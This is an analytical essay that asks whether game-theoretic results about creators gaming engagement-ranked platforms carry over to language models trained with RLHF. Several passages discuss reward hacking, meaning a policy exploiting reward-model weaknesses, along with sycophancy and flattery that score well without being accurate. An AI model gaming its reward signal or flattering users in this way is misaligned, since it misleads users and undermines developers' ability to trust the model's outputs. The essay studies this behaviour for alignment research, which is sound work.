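# Strategic content creators as an analogy for language models trained against learned reward models

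## Two systems that make content for a learned evaluator

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training language models, the systems behind chatbots. People compare pairs of responses, a second network learns from these comparisons to predict which response people will prefer, and training then adjusts the language model to produce responses that this network scores highly. Platforms such as YouTube, TikTok and X have a superficially similar process. A learned ranking system scores each post or video, the scores determine who gets an audience, and creators change their work to suit the ranking system.

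In both systems, a producer makes content and an evaluator scores it. The score is a proxy for the content's true utility, meaning how good it is for the person who receives it, which is harder to measure. Game theorists have proved a fair number of results about creators on platforms, some of them counterintuitive. Whether those results also apply to language models in training depends on what else the two systems have in common.

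### How a platform scores content

A recommender system picks, from a very large stock of items, the few that a given user will see. X's is unusually easy to describe, because the company released the code on 19 January 2026, as PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* reported. According to X, the "For You" feed gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from everywhere else, and a transformer (the kind of neural network that language models also use) predicts how likely the user is to engage with each one. Documentation of the code on Mintlify lists the predicted actions. They include watching a video, sharing, lingering on the post and following its author, but also blocking, muting and reporting. The score is a weighted sum:

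$$\text{score} = \sum_i \text{weight}_i \times P(\text{action}_i)$$

Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. The sum doesn't measure whether the user is glad to have seen the post, so displeasure counts only when the network predicts that the user will act on it.

*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) points out that even a recommender with perfect knowledge of users' tastes could only match them to what creators have decided to make. Creators openly consider the recommender's score when making those decisions. For example, VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* drew five strategies for businesses from the released code. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the usual ways of designing recommenders for ignoring this behavior and treating the stock of content as fixed, and it lists clickbait among the results.

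Headlines at the news site Upworthy show the adaptation on a small scale. The site commonly required its editors to propose 25 headlines for a story, then tested the most promising by showing different versions to readers at random. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 22,743 of these trials, with about 105,000 variations and 5.7 million clicks. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% in relative terms. Digital Content Next's *Do negative headlines drive news traffic* (2023) puts the average click rate at 1.39%, so one more negative word takes it to about 1.42%, or three extra clicks for every 10,000 times the headline appears. The gain is small, but adding the word takes almost no effort and doesn't require changing the story.

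The study measured only clicks, so it does not establish that the negative headlines left readers worse off. Upworthy's evaluator was also a click count rather than a trained network. However, a network that predicts clicks accurately will also have to predict the 2.3% increase from a negative word.

A feature is gaming when it raises the score and lowers true utility. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators as choosing how much quality and how much gaming to put into each piece. It gives the example of YouTube, which used to count clicks among its objectives. A creator could win clicks with a better video or a more sensational thumbnail.

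### How RLHF scores a language model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) divides the standard procedure into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a model that has already learned to continue text, using good example responses. This produces the reference model, from which the later reinforcement learning starts.

The next step is to collect human comparisons. Liu and colleagues reproduce one from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on chatbot responses. Somebody asked whether the chatbot knew who the South African president was. One model replied with just a name, Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions can change and that the latest sources are worth checking. The person preferred the longer reply. Judgements like this are much easier to collect than ideal answers, because choosing between two responses takes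 less work than writing one. However, the label records only which response the person preferred, not whether they preferred it because it was correct, because it was longer or because it sounded careful.

The reward model turns the comparisons into a number. It is often a language model whose output layer developers have replaced with one that gives a single score, $r(x,y)$, for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects scores to choices. If $y_w$ is the response that won and $y_l$ the one that lost, then

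$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have an even chance of winning. A response with a one-point lead wins 73% of the time, and one with a two-point lead wins 88%. To fit the reward model, developers adjust its parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every response's score for a given prompt changes no prediction. The scale therefore has no natural mark below which a response is worse than no response at all.

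In the last stage training changes the language model itself, now regarded as a policy, a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The aim is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, in nats, and $\beta$ sets the penalty per nat. Liu and colleagues point out that without this penalty, the policy may drift far from where it started and exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

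This maximisation has an exact solution, which Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, put to use:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. In their example, the reference model answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, the scores are 1 and 2, and $\beta$ is 1. The best policy gives the neutral response 23% of the time. The average score rises from 1.10 to 1.23, and the penalty rises from 0 to 0.07 nats. Any further shift would raise the score by less than it added to the penalty. Practical training algorithms are designed to reach this optimum but only approximate it.

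### Best responses, equilibria and commitments

The theorems about creators use a few terms defined in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), which translates game theory into the language of reinforcement learning. A best response is the choice that serves a player best, given what the others do. Strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by deviating alone. Some games have an equilibrium only if players randomise. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, and the only equilibrium has each player choosing heads at random half the time. Garrido-Merchán proves that in a game with a single player, a Nash equilibrium is simply a strategy that maximises that player's payoff.

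In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy or rule, and followers see it and respond. Committing can itself benefit the leader. In Garrido-Merchán's example, the leader earns 2 if both sides move at once, but 3.5 on average if it publicly commits to an even mixture of two actions, one of which it would never play otherwise. The leader earns more because the mixture changes what the follower does.

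Several authors describe RLHF as a Stackelberg game, but they disagree on who leads. For Garrido-Merchán, the leader is the designer who picks the reward model and the size of the penalty, and the follower is the process that optimises the policy. On this view, a policy that exploits errors in the score is responding as a follower would, like a contractor working to a badly written contract. Wang and colleagues assign the roles the same way and show that the leader can gain by misreporting scores. In their political example, announcing scores of 0 and 3 instead of the honest 1 and 2 brings the neutral response up to 69% and raises the user's average utility from 1.23 to 1.69.

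Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, reverse the order. They study developers who keep retraining the reward model on the current policy's responses, so the policy moves first and the reward model adapts. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses two policies and no reward model. One policy gives a response, and the other sees it and tries to improve on it. I don't think this is a contradiction, since the procedures differ.

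The designer-first order fits the plain pipeline, where the reward model stays frozen while the policy trains.

That order also fits a platform, which commits to a scoring rule before creators respond. But a platform has many creators, who respond to one another as well as to the rule. In the game that Immorlica and colleagues analyse, all the creators choose their content simultaneously, and the theorems describe the Nash equilibrium among them. So even if RLHF is a Stackelberg game, its single follower may not behave like many competing creators.

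### What corresponds to what

| On a platform | In RLHF | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | Policy | Both produce content for a score, but a creator chooses, while a training algorithm adjusts the policy |
| Recommender's score | Reward model's score | Close: both come from networks that learn from human reactions |
| User's enjoyment | What people would endorse on reflection | Close: both are true utility, which neither score measures directly |
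| Production cost | KL penalty | Loose: a creator spends time and money, while the designer writes the penalty and can change it |
| Rival creators | Perhaps nothing | The standard objective contains one policy and a fixed score |
| A user who leaves | Perhaps nothing | The reward model scores whatever response it receives |

The last two rows include "perhaps" because language models may have partial counterparts to rivals and to users who can leave. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys a family of methods that train a policy to win comparisons against a second policy, which is something like a rival. Creators also face users who can leave. In the model of Immorlica and colleagues, a user refuses any content whose true utility is below zero, however high its score. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its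 title with the survey by Liu and colleagues, mentions closing the tab as a signal that developers might one day train on. Training on that signal would make a departing user's reaction part of the score, but it would not let the user refuse content regardless of its score.

### The argument in four premises

The case for carrying results from creators over to language models runs like this:

1. The producer's output settles where score minus cost is highest.
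2. The score rises with features that users dislike, as well as with quality.
3. Those features are cheaper than quality.
4. The forces that fix the creators' equilibrium also exist in training.

The first premise fits the language model better than it fits some creators, because the language model's training objective is score minus cost. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* catalogues some models in which a creator's reward depends on the scores themselves and others in which it depends on the number of recommendations won. A creator rewarded only for winning recommendations gains nothing from a higher score that doesn't move it past a competitor.

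Evidence from both platforms and language models supports the second premise. Platforms have clickbait, and Lambert points to research on how current RLHF techniques promote sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. The PRISM comparison suggests one way a reward model can develop this kind of flaw. If people often prefer the answer that is both correct and carefully worded, the reward model can learn to reward careful wording even when the answer is incorrect.

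The relative effort of gaming and quality is harder to translate to language models. Immorlica and colleagues assume that a creator can gain extra engagement with less effort through gaming than through quality. They reasonably argue that making a tweet more sensational takes a few words, while checking its facts takes time. For a policy, the relevant quantity is the penalty for producing a feature, which depends on how rarely the reference model already produces it. Flattery may well incur a smaller penalty than accuracy, but this depends on the particular reference model and has to be measured.

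If all three are true, they support the weak conclusion that scores get gamed. This is useful to know, but RLHF researchers found it out without studying YouTube. Lambert describes the reward model's score as a proxy objective and discusses overoptimisation, the stage of training at which the score still rises while true utility falls.

The strong conclusion is that the equilibrium theorems also hold for RLHF. This would be much more useful, because the theorems make specific and unexpected predictions. For example, Immorlica and colleagues prove that the average quality of what users consume can fall when gaming becomes harder. If that held in RLHF, a developer who made flattery harder could end up with worse answers.

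Only the fourth premise can establish the strong conclusion, and it has the least support. Garrido-Merchán usefully distinguishes models that are identical under two names, models that a theorem connects by a map preserving their solutions, and models that merely share a form. A shared form is not enough to transfer a theorem from one model to another. Without rivals or an exit option for users, the creators' game has one player facing a fixed score, so its equilibrium is simply a maximum of that score. A proof that relies on a rival's best response or a user's refusal therefore does not apply to training, even if the theorem's conclusion sounds plausible for a chatbot. Testing the strong conclusion requires checking which of these missing elements each theorem's proof uses.

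## What is proved about creators who chase engagement

Most earlier models of competing creators assumed that a creator gains from winning recommendations or from a high score, regardless of whether the content benefits the user. Immorlica and colleagues (The Web Conference, 2024) added gaming and a user who can refuse the content. Their model produces several surprising results, most of which appear in an example small enough to solve by hand.

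### The model

Each creator makes one piece of content with quality $q$ and gaming $g$. Both are zero for content that took no effort. Quality measures effort that benefits the user, not how much the user likes the result. A user can still dislike a carefully researched video if it contains enough gaming.

The authors' first example, which has Twitter in mind, uses simple formulas:

$$\text{cost} = q + \gamma g \qquad \text{engagement} = q + g \qquad \text{utility} = q - \frac{g}{t} + \alpha$$

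A unit of quality costs the creator 1, and a unit of gaming costs $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1. Both add equally to engagement, so gaming raises it at lower cost. In the Twitter example, gaming means being offensive, which provokes people into retweeting with a comment, and the platform counts those retweets like any others. The higher the user's tolerance $t$, the less a unit of gaming bothers them. The baseline utility $\alpha$ is what the user gets from content that took no effort. A utility of zero means the user would be just as happy doing something else.

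The game then runs as follows:

1. At least two creators choose their content simultaneously. They know what mix of tolerances the users have, but not which user will arrive.
2. One user arrives. Each tolerance in the mix is equally likely.
3. The platform knows the user's tolerance. It sets aside any content that would give this user negative utility and recommends whatever scores highest among the rest, choosing at random if there is a tie.
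4. The user consumes the recommended content.

A creator earns 1 if the platform recommends their content and 0 otherwise, and pays the production cost either way.

The model assumes that users know exactly how much they will enjoy something before they consume it. This looks odd for clickbait, since a misleading headline works because users don't know. Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge this simplification, and in their YouTube example they interpret a refusal as quitting the platform instead of declining to click.

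There is always a symmetric equilibrium, in which all creators use the same randomised strategy (Theorem 1). There can also be asymmetric ones. With three creators, for example, one can make no effort while the other two compete as if they were alone. The theorems below about quality, engagement and welfare concern the symmetric equilibria that the authors could calculate.

### Two creators and one kind of user

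Suppose there are two creators, gaming is free ($\gamma = 0$), the baseline utility is 1 and every user has a tolerance of 1. A user's utility is then $q - g + 1$, and users accept any content with $g \le q + 1$.

If the platform ranks by engagement, gaming raises a creator's score and takes no effort, so each creator games as much as users will accept, which is $g = q + 1$. Engagement is then $q + (q + 1) = 2q + 1$, so the creator with the higher quality wins. Each creator only has to choose how much effort to put into quality.

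No fixed level of quality is stable. If both creators chose a quality of 0.4, each would win half the time, and either could win every time by moving to 0.41. They could keep raising quality until it reached 1, where each would put in effort worth 1 for an even chance at a reward worth 1. Either would then do better to choose a quality of 0. But once one creator does that, the other can win with a quality just above 0, and both have reason to start raising quality again.

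The solution is to randomise. Suppose a creator's rival picks a quality uniformly between 0 and 1. Content of quality $q$ then wins with probability $q$ and costs $q$, so the expected profit is

$$q \times 1 - q = 0$$

for every quality between 0 and 1. Going above 1 means paying more than the prize is worth. Since no choice beats picking uniformly between 0 and 1, it is an equilibrium for both creators to do so.

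The user gets the better of the two items. Its quality is below $q$ only if both items are below $q$, which has probability $q^2$, so its average quality is

$$\int_0^1 (1 - q^2)\,dq = \frac{2}{3}$$

The gaming in that item averages $2/3 + 1 = 5/3$. The user's utility is $q - (q+1) + 1 = 0$ however good the content is, because creators add just enough gaming to cancel everything the user would have enjoyed.

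Now suppose that the platform recommends at random from whatever the user would accept. Each creator is recommended half the time regardless of quality or gaming, so both creators put no effort into either. The user gets content with no quality and no gaming, for a utility of $0 - 0 + 1 = 1$.

Finally, suppose the platform could rank by quality alone. This is an idealized case, because a platform usually can't observe quality directly. The prize and costs are the same as before, so creators again choose quality uniformly between 0 and 1, and the user again gets an average quality of 2/3. But gaming no longer helps creators win, so they don't do it. The user's average utility is $2/3 - 0 + 1 = 5/3$.

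| What the platform does | Quality consumed | Gaming consumed | Engagement | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks by engagement | 2/3 | 5/3 | 7/3 | 0 |
| Recommends at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ranks by quality | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 5/3 |

The zeros for gaming in the last two rows depend on selecting the equilibrium without gaming. When gaming takes no effort and brings no benefit, creators have no reason to avoid it. If gaming took even a tiny amount of effort, that would be enough to justify the selection.

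### Quality and gaming rise together

In this example, each extra unit of quality comes with an extra unit of gaming under engagement ranking. More generally, Theorem 3 proves that if all users have the same tolerance and gaming has a cost, then in any Nash equilibrium, content with more gaming has at least as much quality. The example doesn't meet the theorem's conditions because gaming is free, but it shows the same pattern.

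The proof starts with a creator who wants to reach a certain level of engagement as cheaply as possible. Gaming is the cheaper route, so the creator relies on it until users are about to refuse the content. Beyond that point, more gaming requires more quality to make up for it. If the content had any quality beyond this minimum, the creator could swap some of it for gaming and get the same engagement for less money. In the linear example, the minimum quality for a given amount of gaming is

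$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{g}{t} - \alpha\right)$$

This never falls as $g$ rises. Creators who don't want to compete make effortless content, where both are zero, which fits the same pattern.

The conclusion that quality and gaming are complements, and that even high-quality content will have clickbait headlines, depends on the same creators choosing both. *After One-Click Video* (2026) describes a toy model in which gaming instead crowds out quality. Some producers make good content, and others mass-produce content to do well on a platform's trial-viewing metrics. If the amount of new content triples and all the added items just pass the platform's bar, good content makes up only about 7% of the top pool.

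The result also weakens when users differ in tolerance. Under Proposition 2, all equilibrium content, except possibly effortless content, lies on a set of curves, one for each level of tolerance, and quality and gaming rise together along each curve. But content for very tolerant users can have more gaming and less quality than content for intolerant users, so the correlation across all content could be negative.

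### The Twitter test

Immorlica and colleagues looked for a positive correlation in data from *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). That study recruited Twitter users in February 2023 and recorded the first ten tweets in each user's engagement-ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants answered questions about every tweet. Immorlica and colleagues describe the dataset as having 1,730 participants, but it has 1,730 survey responses from 806 people, more than half of whom took part more than once.

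Immorlica and colleagues measured gaming by readers' ratings, from 0 to 4, of how angry a tweet's author seemed, and quality by the tweet's number of favourites, now called likes. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if the angrier tweet always has more favourites and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

| Feed | All tweets | Political | Non-political |
|---|---|---|---|
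| Engagement-ranked | 0.131 | 0.092 | 0.048 |
| Chronological | 0.086 | 0.138 | 0.004 |

These correlations are all positive, and all but the last are statistically significant, but they are small. Even a correlation of 0.131 means that a tweet's rank for anger accounts for less than 2% of the variation in its rank for favourites. The paper calls the correlation somewhat weak and suggests that people may use the anger scale differently.

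A bigger problem is that favourites are a form of engagement. In the ranking formula that Twitter published in 2023, a favourite counted half as much as a retweet, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*. The model assumes that gaming raises engagement, so anger may attract favourites directly. The correlation would then be positive even if angry tweets were no better than calm ones. The correlations were also positive for many other emotions, including pleasant ones, as one would expect if people simply favourite emotional tweets.

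There is also reason to doubt that popular content is good. *Ranking by Engagement* (2023) notes that the items with the highest predicted engagement, such as clickbait, spam and scams, often do badly on objective measures of quality. Favourites also depend heavily on exposure. In the data Milli and colleagues collected, the median tweet in the engagement-ranked feed had 744 favourites and was about 15 hours old, compared with 39 favourites and about an hour and a half in the chronological feed.

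Anger is a somewhat better proxy for gaming, at least in politics. Political tweets were angrier in the engagement-ranked feed than in the chronological feed, and a larger share were tweets readers didn't want to see (22% versus 16%). But across all tweets, readers slightly preferred the engagement-ranked feed. They also rated 74% of the engagement-ranked tweets and 82% of the chronological ones as not angry at all, so the test covers little variation in gaming.

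There are two reasons to be more cautious about these numbers. First, the overall correlation in the engagement-ranked feed, 0.131, is higher than the correlation for political or non-political tweets taken separately. This suggests that some of the overall correlation comes from political tweets being both angrier and more popular than the rest. Second, the significance tests treat the ratings as independent, although the same people rated many tweets and the same accounts appeared repeatedly. Elon Musk's tweets alone took up 1,387 of the roughly 17,300 places in the engagement-ranked feeds.

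The data show a weak link between anger and popularity but provide very little evidence about quality. Such evidence would require a measure that doesn't depend on engagement, such as fact-checkers' ratings. Twitter users also differ in tolerance, so even a good measure of quality could show a negative correlation without contradicting the model.

### Costlier gaming lowers quality

Theorem 4 is the result that consumed quality can fall when gaming becomes harder. In the linear example with identical users, it always falls.

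To see why, return to the two creators and let gaming cost $\gamma$ per unit. Content of quality $q$ still needs $q + 1$ units of gaming to compete, so it now costs $q + \gamma(q+1)$. In equilibrium the chance of winning has to equal the cost, as before. The probability that a rival's quality is at most $q$ is therefore

$$F(q) = (1+\gamma)\,q + \gamma$$

until it reaches 1. Nobody will spend more than the prize, so the highest quality anyone makes is $(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$. At the other end, $F(0) = \gamma$, which means that a creator makes content with no quality at all with probability $\gamma$. The user still gets the better of the two items, and its average quality is

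$$\int_0^{\frac{1-\gamma}{1+\gamma}} \big(1 - F(q)^2\big)\,dq = \frac{(1-\gamma) - \frac{1}{3}(1-\gamma^3)}{1+\gamma}$$

| Cost of a unit of gaming | Chance that a creator makes zero quality | Highest quality made | Average quality consumed | User's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.083 |

The prize limits how much a creator will spend in total. If gaming is free, creators spend all of that money on quality. If it isn't, they have to spend some of it on gaming, because a rival who games more will outrank them.

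The last column of the table shows that, in this example, making gaming harder makes the content worse but leaves users slightly better off, because they have less gaming to put up with. Users get positive utility only from items with no quality and less than the maximum tolerable gaming. The platform recommends such an item only if both creators made one, which happens with probability $\gamma^2$. The gaming in the winning item then averages 2/3, leaving a utility of 1/3, so the overall average is $\gamma^2/3$, which rises with $\gamma$. So even if the theorem carried over to chatbots, making flattery harder wouldn't necessarily lower the true utility of the answers.

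Immorlica and colleagues see a reason for platforms to keep releasing their algorithms. A creator who doesn't know how the platform calculates scores has to work to find out. Publishing the formula removes that work, so it should raise the quality of the content that users consume.

This seems plausible, with some qualifications. Real releases are incomplete. The NYU Center for Social Media and Politics found that Twitter's lacked key parameters and model weights. Releases also go out of date because platforms often adjust their weights, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us* points out. And creators mostly need to learn a formula only once, while $\gamma$ is a cost for every unit of gaming. A creator who has already worked out that outrage gets retweets doesn't have to learn it again for the next tweet.

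Theorem 5 compares engagement ranking with the ideal of ranking by quality. If users are identical, the two lead to the same consumed quality when gaming is free, as in the first worked case, and engagement ranking does strictly worse when it isn't. A platform with identical users that cares about quality would therefore have reason to aim for free gaming. If users differ, free gaming no longer guarantees that engagement ranking matches the ideal.

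### When engagement ranking loses on engagement

For any fixed collection of content, ranking by engagement gets the most engagement by definition. But Theorem 7 shows that once creators have adapted to each system, ranking by engagement can get less engagement than ranking by quality. The proof uses many user groups with different tolerances, but two groups are enough to show how it works.

This example again has two creators, free gaming and a baseline utility of 1, but half of the users have almost no tolerance for gaming and the other half have a tolerance of 0.5. A creator can aim at the intolerant users with content that has practically no gaming, which gets engagement $q$. Or the creator can aim at the tolerant users, who will accept $0.5(q+1)$ units of gaming, and get engagement $1.5q + 0.5$. Tolerant users accept both kinds of content, but intolerant users accept only the first.

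In the authors' equilibrium, each creator aims at each group half the time. Content for intolerant users has a quality between 0 and 0.5, and content for tolerant users has a quality between 0 and 0.25, with every value in the range equally likely. It's possible to check that neither creator can do better:

- Content of quality $q$ for intolerant users wins an intolerant user with probability $1/2 + q$, because half the time the rival has aimed elsewhere. It wins a tolerant user with probability $q$, when the rival has also aimed at intolerant users but with lower quality. The average is $1/4 + q$, and subtracting the cost leaves $1/4$.
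- Content of quality $q$ for tolerant users never wins an intolerant user. It wins a tolerant user with probability $1/2 + 2q$. The average is again $1/4 + q$, and the profit is again $1/4$.

When the users were identical, competition drove each creator's profit to zero. Here each creator keeps a profit of 1/4, because the creators are often not competing for the same user.

An intolerant user has two acceptable items to choose from a quarter of the time, one item half the time and nothing the rest of the time. The corresponding average engagement is 1/3, 1/4 and 0, so the overall average is

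$$\tfrac14 \times \tfrac13 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 \times 0 \approx 0.21$$

For a tolerant user, average engagement is 0.75 if both creators aimed at tolerant users, 0.69 if one did and 0.33 if neither did, which averages to 0.61. Average engagement across all users is therefore about 0.41 under engagement ranking. Under quality ranking, it is 0.67, because creators compete for the whole audience with gaming-free content that everybody accepts.

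The main reason is that splitting the audience weakens the incentive to invest in quality. Average consumed quality in this example is 0.20, compared with 0.67 under quality ranking. Proposition 6 shows that with $N$ sufficiently different groups, consumed quality under engagement ranking can be at most $1/N$ even though gaming is free, while under quality ranking it stays at 2/3.

The example also shows how quality and gaming can be negatively correlated overall. Content for the intolerant group has an average quality of 0.25 and almost no gaming, while content for the tolerant group has an average quality of 0.125 and more than half a unit of gaming.

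Theorem 7 only proves that this can happen. The tolerances were chosen to be far enough apart to divide the audience but low enough that gaming can't produce much engagement by itself. If the tolerant group in the example had a tolerance of 2 instead of 0.5, engagement ranking would get about 1.05 and easily beat quality ranking. If all users are identical, engagement ranking never gets less engagement than quality ranking (Proposition 8). In the first worked case, it got 7/3, against 2/3 for quality ranking.

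So a platform would need to know a lot about its users before switching to quality ranking for the sake of engagement. It would also need to measure quality, which the paper suggests doing by asking a small number of users for feedback. Milli and colleagues tried something similar by re-ranking a fixed set of about twenty tweets for each participant according to which ones they said they wanted to see. The resulting feeds contained less anger and partisanship. However, the fall in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, so what users say they want isn't a clean measure of quality either. The experiment also couldn't show how creators would respond to such a ranking.

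### When users would be better off with random recommendations

Theorem 9 compares users' welfare, meaning their average utility, under engagement ranking and random recommendation. In the linear example with identical users, engagement ranking gives strictly lower welfare when the baseline utility is positive. In the worked case, welfare is 0 under engagement ranking and 1 under random recommendation. If the baseline is zero or negative, welfare is zero under both systems.

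The comparison allows creators to adapt to how the platform recommends content. If the platform in the worked case switched to random recommendations after creators had made their content for engagement ranking, users would still get a utility of 0, because every available item has exactly enough gaming to cancel its benefits. Users would be better off only after creators learned that gaming no longer helped them get recommended and stopped doing it. Creators would also stop investing in quality, but users would still prefer this effortless content to good content full of gaming.

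This makes the positive baseline an important assumption. It's reasonable for a feed of friends' holiday photos, which people enjoy even if nobody put much work into them, but less so for investigative journalism, where an effortless version might be worth nothing. For such content, the theorem doesn't show that users are better off with random recommendation.

*Ranking by Engagement* reports that experiments consistently find that people with engagement-ranked feeds keep using a platform substantially more than people with chronological ones. This seems to count against the suggestion by Immorlica and colleagues that engagement ranking might fail to retain users in the long run, especially if they can move to a competing platform.

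These experiments make the version of the theorem with identical users and free gaming look too extreme. In that version, every item gives users exactly zero utility, so reordering the feed shouldn't affect whether they stay. In reality it does, perhaps because people differ and a good ranking shows each person content that they like more than others do. The experiments don't refute the theorem, though, because they change the feed for some users while creators keep making content for the existing system.

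The theorem does have exceptions when users differ. To construct them, the authors use a second example based on watch time. Here quality is substance that makes people want to continue watching, and gaming is whatever keeps them watching after they have stopped enjoying it. The utility formula is the earlier one with a baseline of 1, multiplied by the user's tolerance and by a constant:

$$\text{utility} = W t \left(q - \frac{g}{t} + 1\right)$$

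Suppose again that there are two creators, gaming takes no effort, and one of two equally large groups of users has almost no tolerance. If the other group's tolerance is slightly higher, engagement ranking can be better for users than random recommendation (Proposition 10). If that tolerance is 0.1, for example, average user welfare is at least 11% higher than under random recommendation, by the paper's formula. If the other group's tolerance is 0.5 or more, engagement ranking is worse (Proposition 11) and provides at most three-eighths of the welfare of random recommendation.

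Content aimed at the less tolerant group has little gaming relative to its quality, so more tolerant users also get positive utility from it. When the groups are similar, this content scores highest and the platform recommends it to everyone. When the groups are very different, content with a lot of gaming scores higher among the more tolerant users. Those users then benefit only if both creators aim at the less tolerant group, which happens a quarter of the time.

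The exception also depends on the new utility formula. The formula multiplies by $t$, so users with almost no tolerance get almost nothing from effortless content and have little to lose from engagement ranking. In the first example, effortless content was worth 1 to every user. According to the paper, the extra factor of $t$ is necessary for both propositions.

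## Rivalry between producers: which results need it and where training has it

The theorems of the last section assume at least two creators, while the standard RLHF objective contains one policy. Removing the second creator from the worked case with free gaming, a baseline utility of 1 and a tolerance of 1 shows what that creator contributes.

### One creator, paid by rank or by score

In the game that Immorlica and colleagues analyse, creators are rewarded by rank: a creator earns 1 for being recommended, however high the winning score was. A lone creator wins with any content the user will accept, and the acceptable content that takes the least effort has no quality. Gaming would earn the creator nothing more, so the creator leaves it out if it takes any effort. The user's utility is $0 - 0 + 1 = 1$. With two creators it was 0, so under reward by rank the rival causes all of the gaming.

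Now suppose the creator earns an amount equal to the engagement itself, so that every increase in the score pays. The original linear cost doesn't work here. A unit of quality costs 1 but adds 2 to engagement, because it also lets the creator add a unit of gaming before the user refuses, and the creator would go on adding both forever. So let quality get more expensive as it rises, with a cost of $q^2/2$. The creator then maximises

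$$q + g - \tfrac{1}{2}q^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g \le q + 1$$

Gaming subtracts nothing from the creator's payoff, so the creator uses as much as the user will accept, and the payoff becomes $2q + 1 - q^2/2$. This is highest at a quality of 2, where the gaming level is 3. The user's utility is then $2 - 3 + 1 = 0$, the same as with two creators.

If the user can't refuse, the creator increases gaming, $g$, without limit. Quality also drops from 2 to 1, because the creator no longer needs to raise it in order to add more gaming.

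| Creators and payment | Quality consumed | Gaming consumed | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, paid by rank | 2/3 | 5/3 | 0 |
| One, paid by rank | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One, paid by score | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| One, paid by score, user can't refuse | 1 | No limit | No lower limit |

The quality levels in the first and third rows aren't comparable, because the costs differ. The zeros in the last column can still be compared, because in both cases the producer adds gaming until the user is about to refuse.

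Rewarding producers by score can therefore cause gaming even without rivalry, and RLHF rewards a policy by score. The policy's objective contains $r(x,y)$ itself, so a rise from 5 to 6 adds as much to the objective as a rise from 1 to 2, whatever any other model does.

Real creators are often rewarded for a mixture of exposure and engagement. *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (Acharya, Vangala and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the chance that the platform shows a user some content by how much that user engages with it. For a lone producer whose content is always shown, that chance is 1, so the reward is just the engagement score.

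A developer could also reward a policy for beating a fixed reference answer. The reference answer never changes in response to the policy, so the chance of beating it is just another score, not a form of rivalry. This score flattens out as the policy's lead grows. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a two-point lead wins 88% of the time and a four-point lead 98%, so the second two points gained through flattery would add much less reward than the first two.

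### Why creators randomise, and why a policy does

*Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) studies a market without gaming. Users and content are lists of numbers (vectors), and the platform shows each user the content that best matches their vector. The direction of a content vector is its genre and its length is its quality. A producer's profit is the number of users won minus the vector's length raised to a power $\beta$, which is unrelated to the penalty weight in RLHF. With at least two producers, there is no equilibrium in which each makes one fixed item (Proposition 1), because a slight improvement breaks any tie, as in the last section. A randomised equilibrium always exists, and in a symmetric one each producer makes any particular piece of content with probability zero.

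With one user, the solution is short enough to work out. A producer facing $P - 1$ rivals wins with quality $q$ if all of them are below it, and in equilibrium this chance must equal the cost:

$$F(q)^{P-1} = q^{\beta}$$

With two producers and $\beta = 1$, this is the uniform distribution from the last section. With $P$ producers and the same $\beta$, each producer's average quality is $1/P$, and the best item's average quality is $P/(2P-1)$, which is 0.67 for two producers and 0.53 for ten. A lone producer would make nothing, so adding a second raises the best item's average quality from 0 to 0.67. Each further producer lowers it slightly, because producers put in less effort when they expect to win less often.

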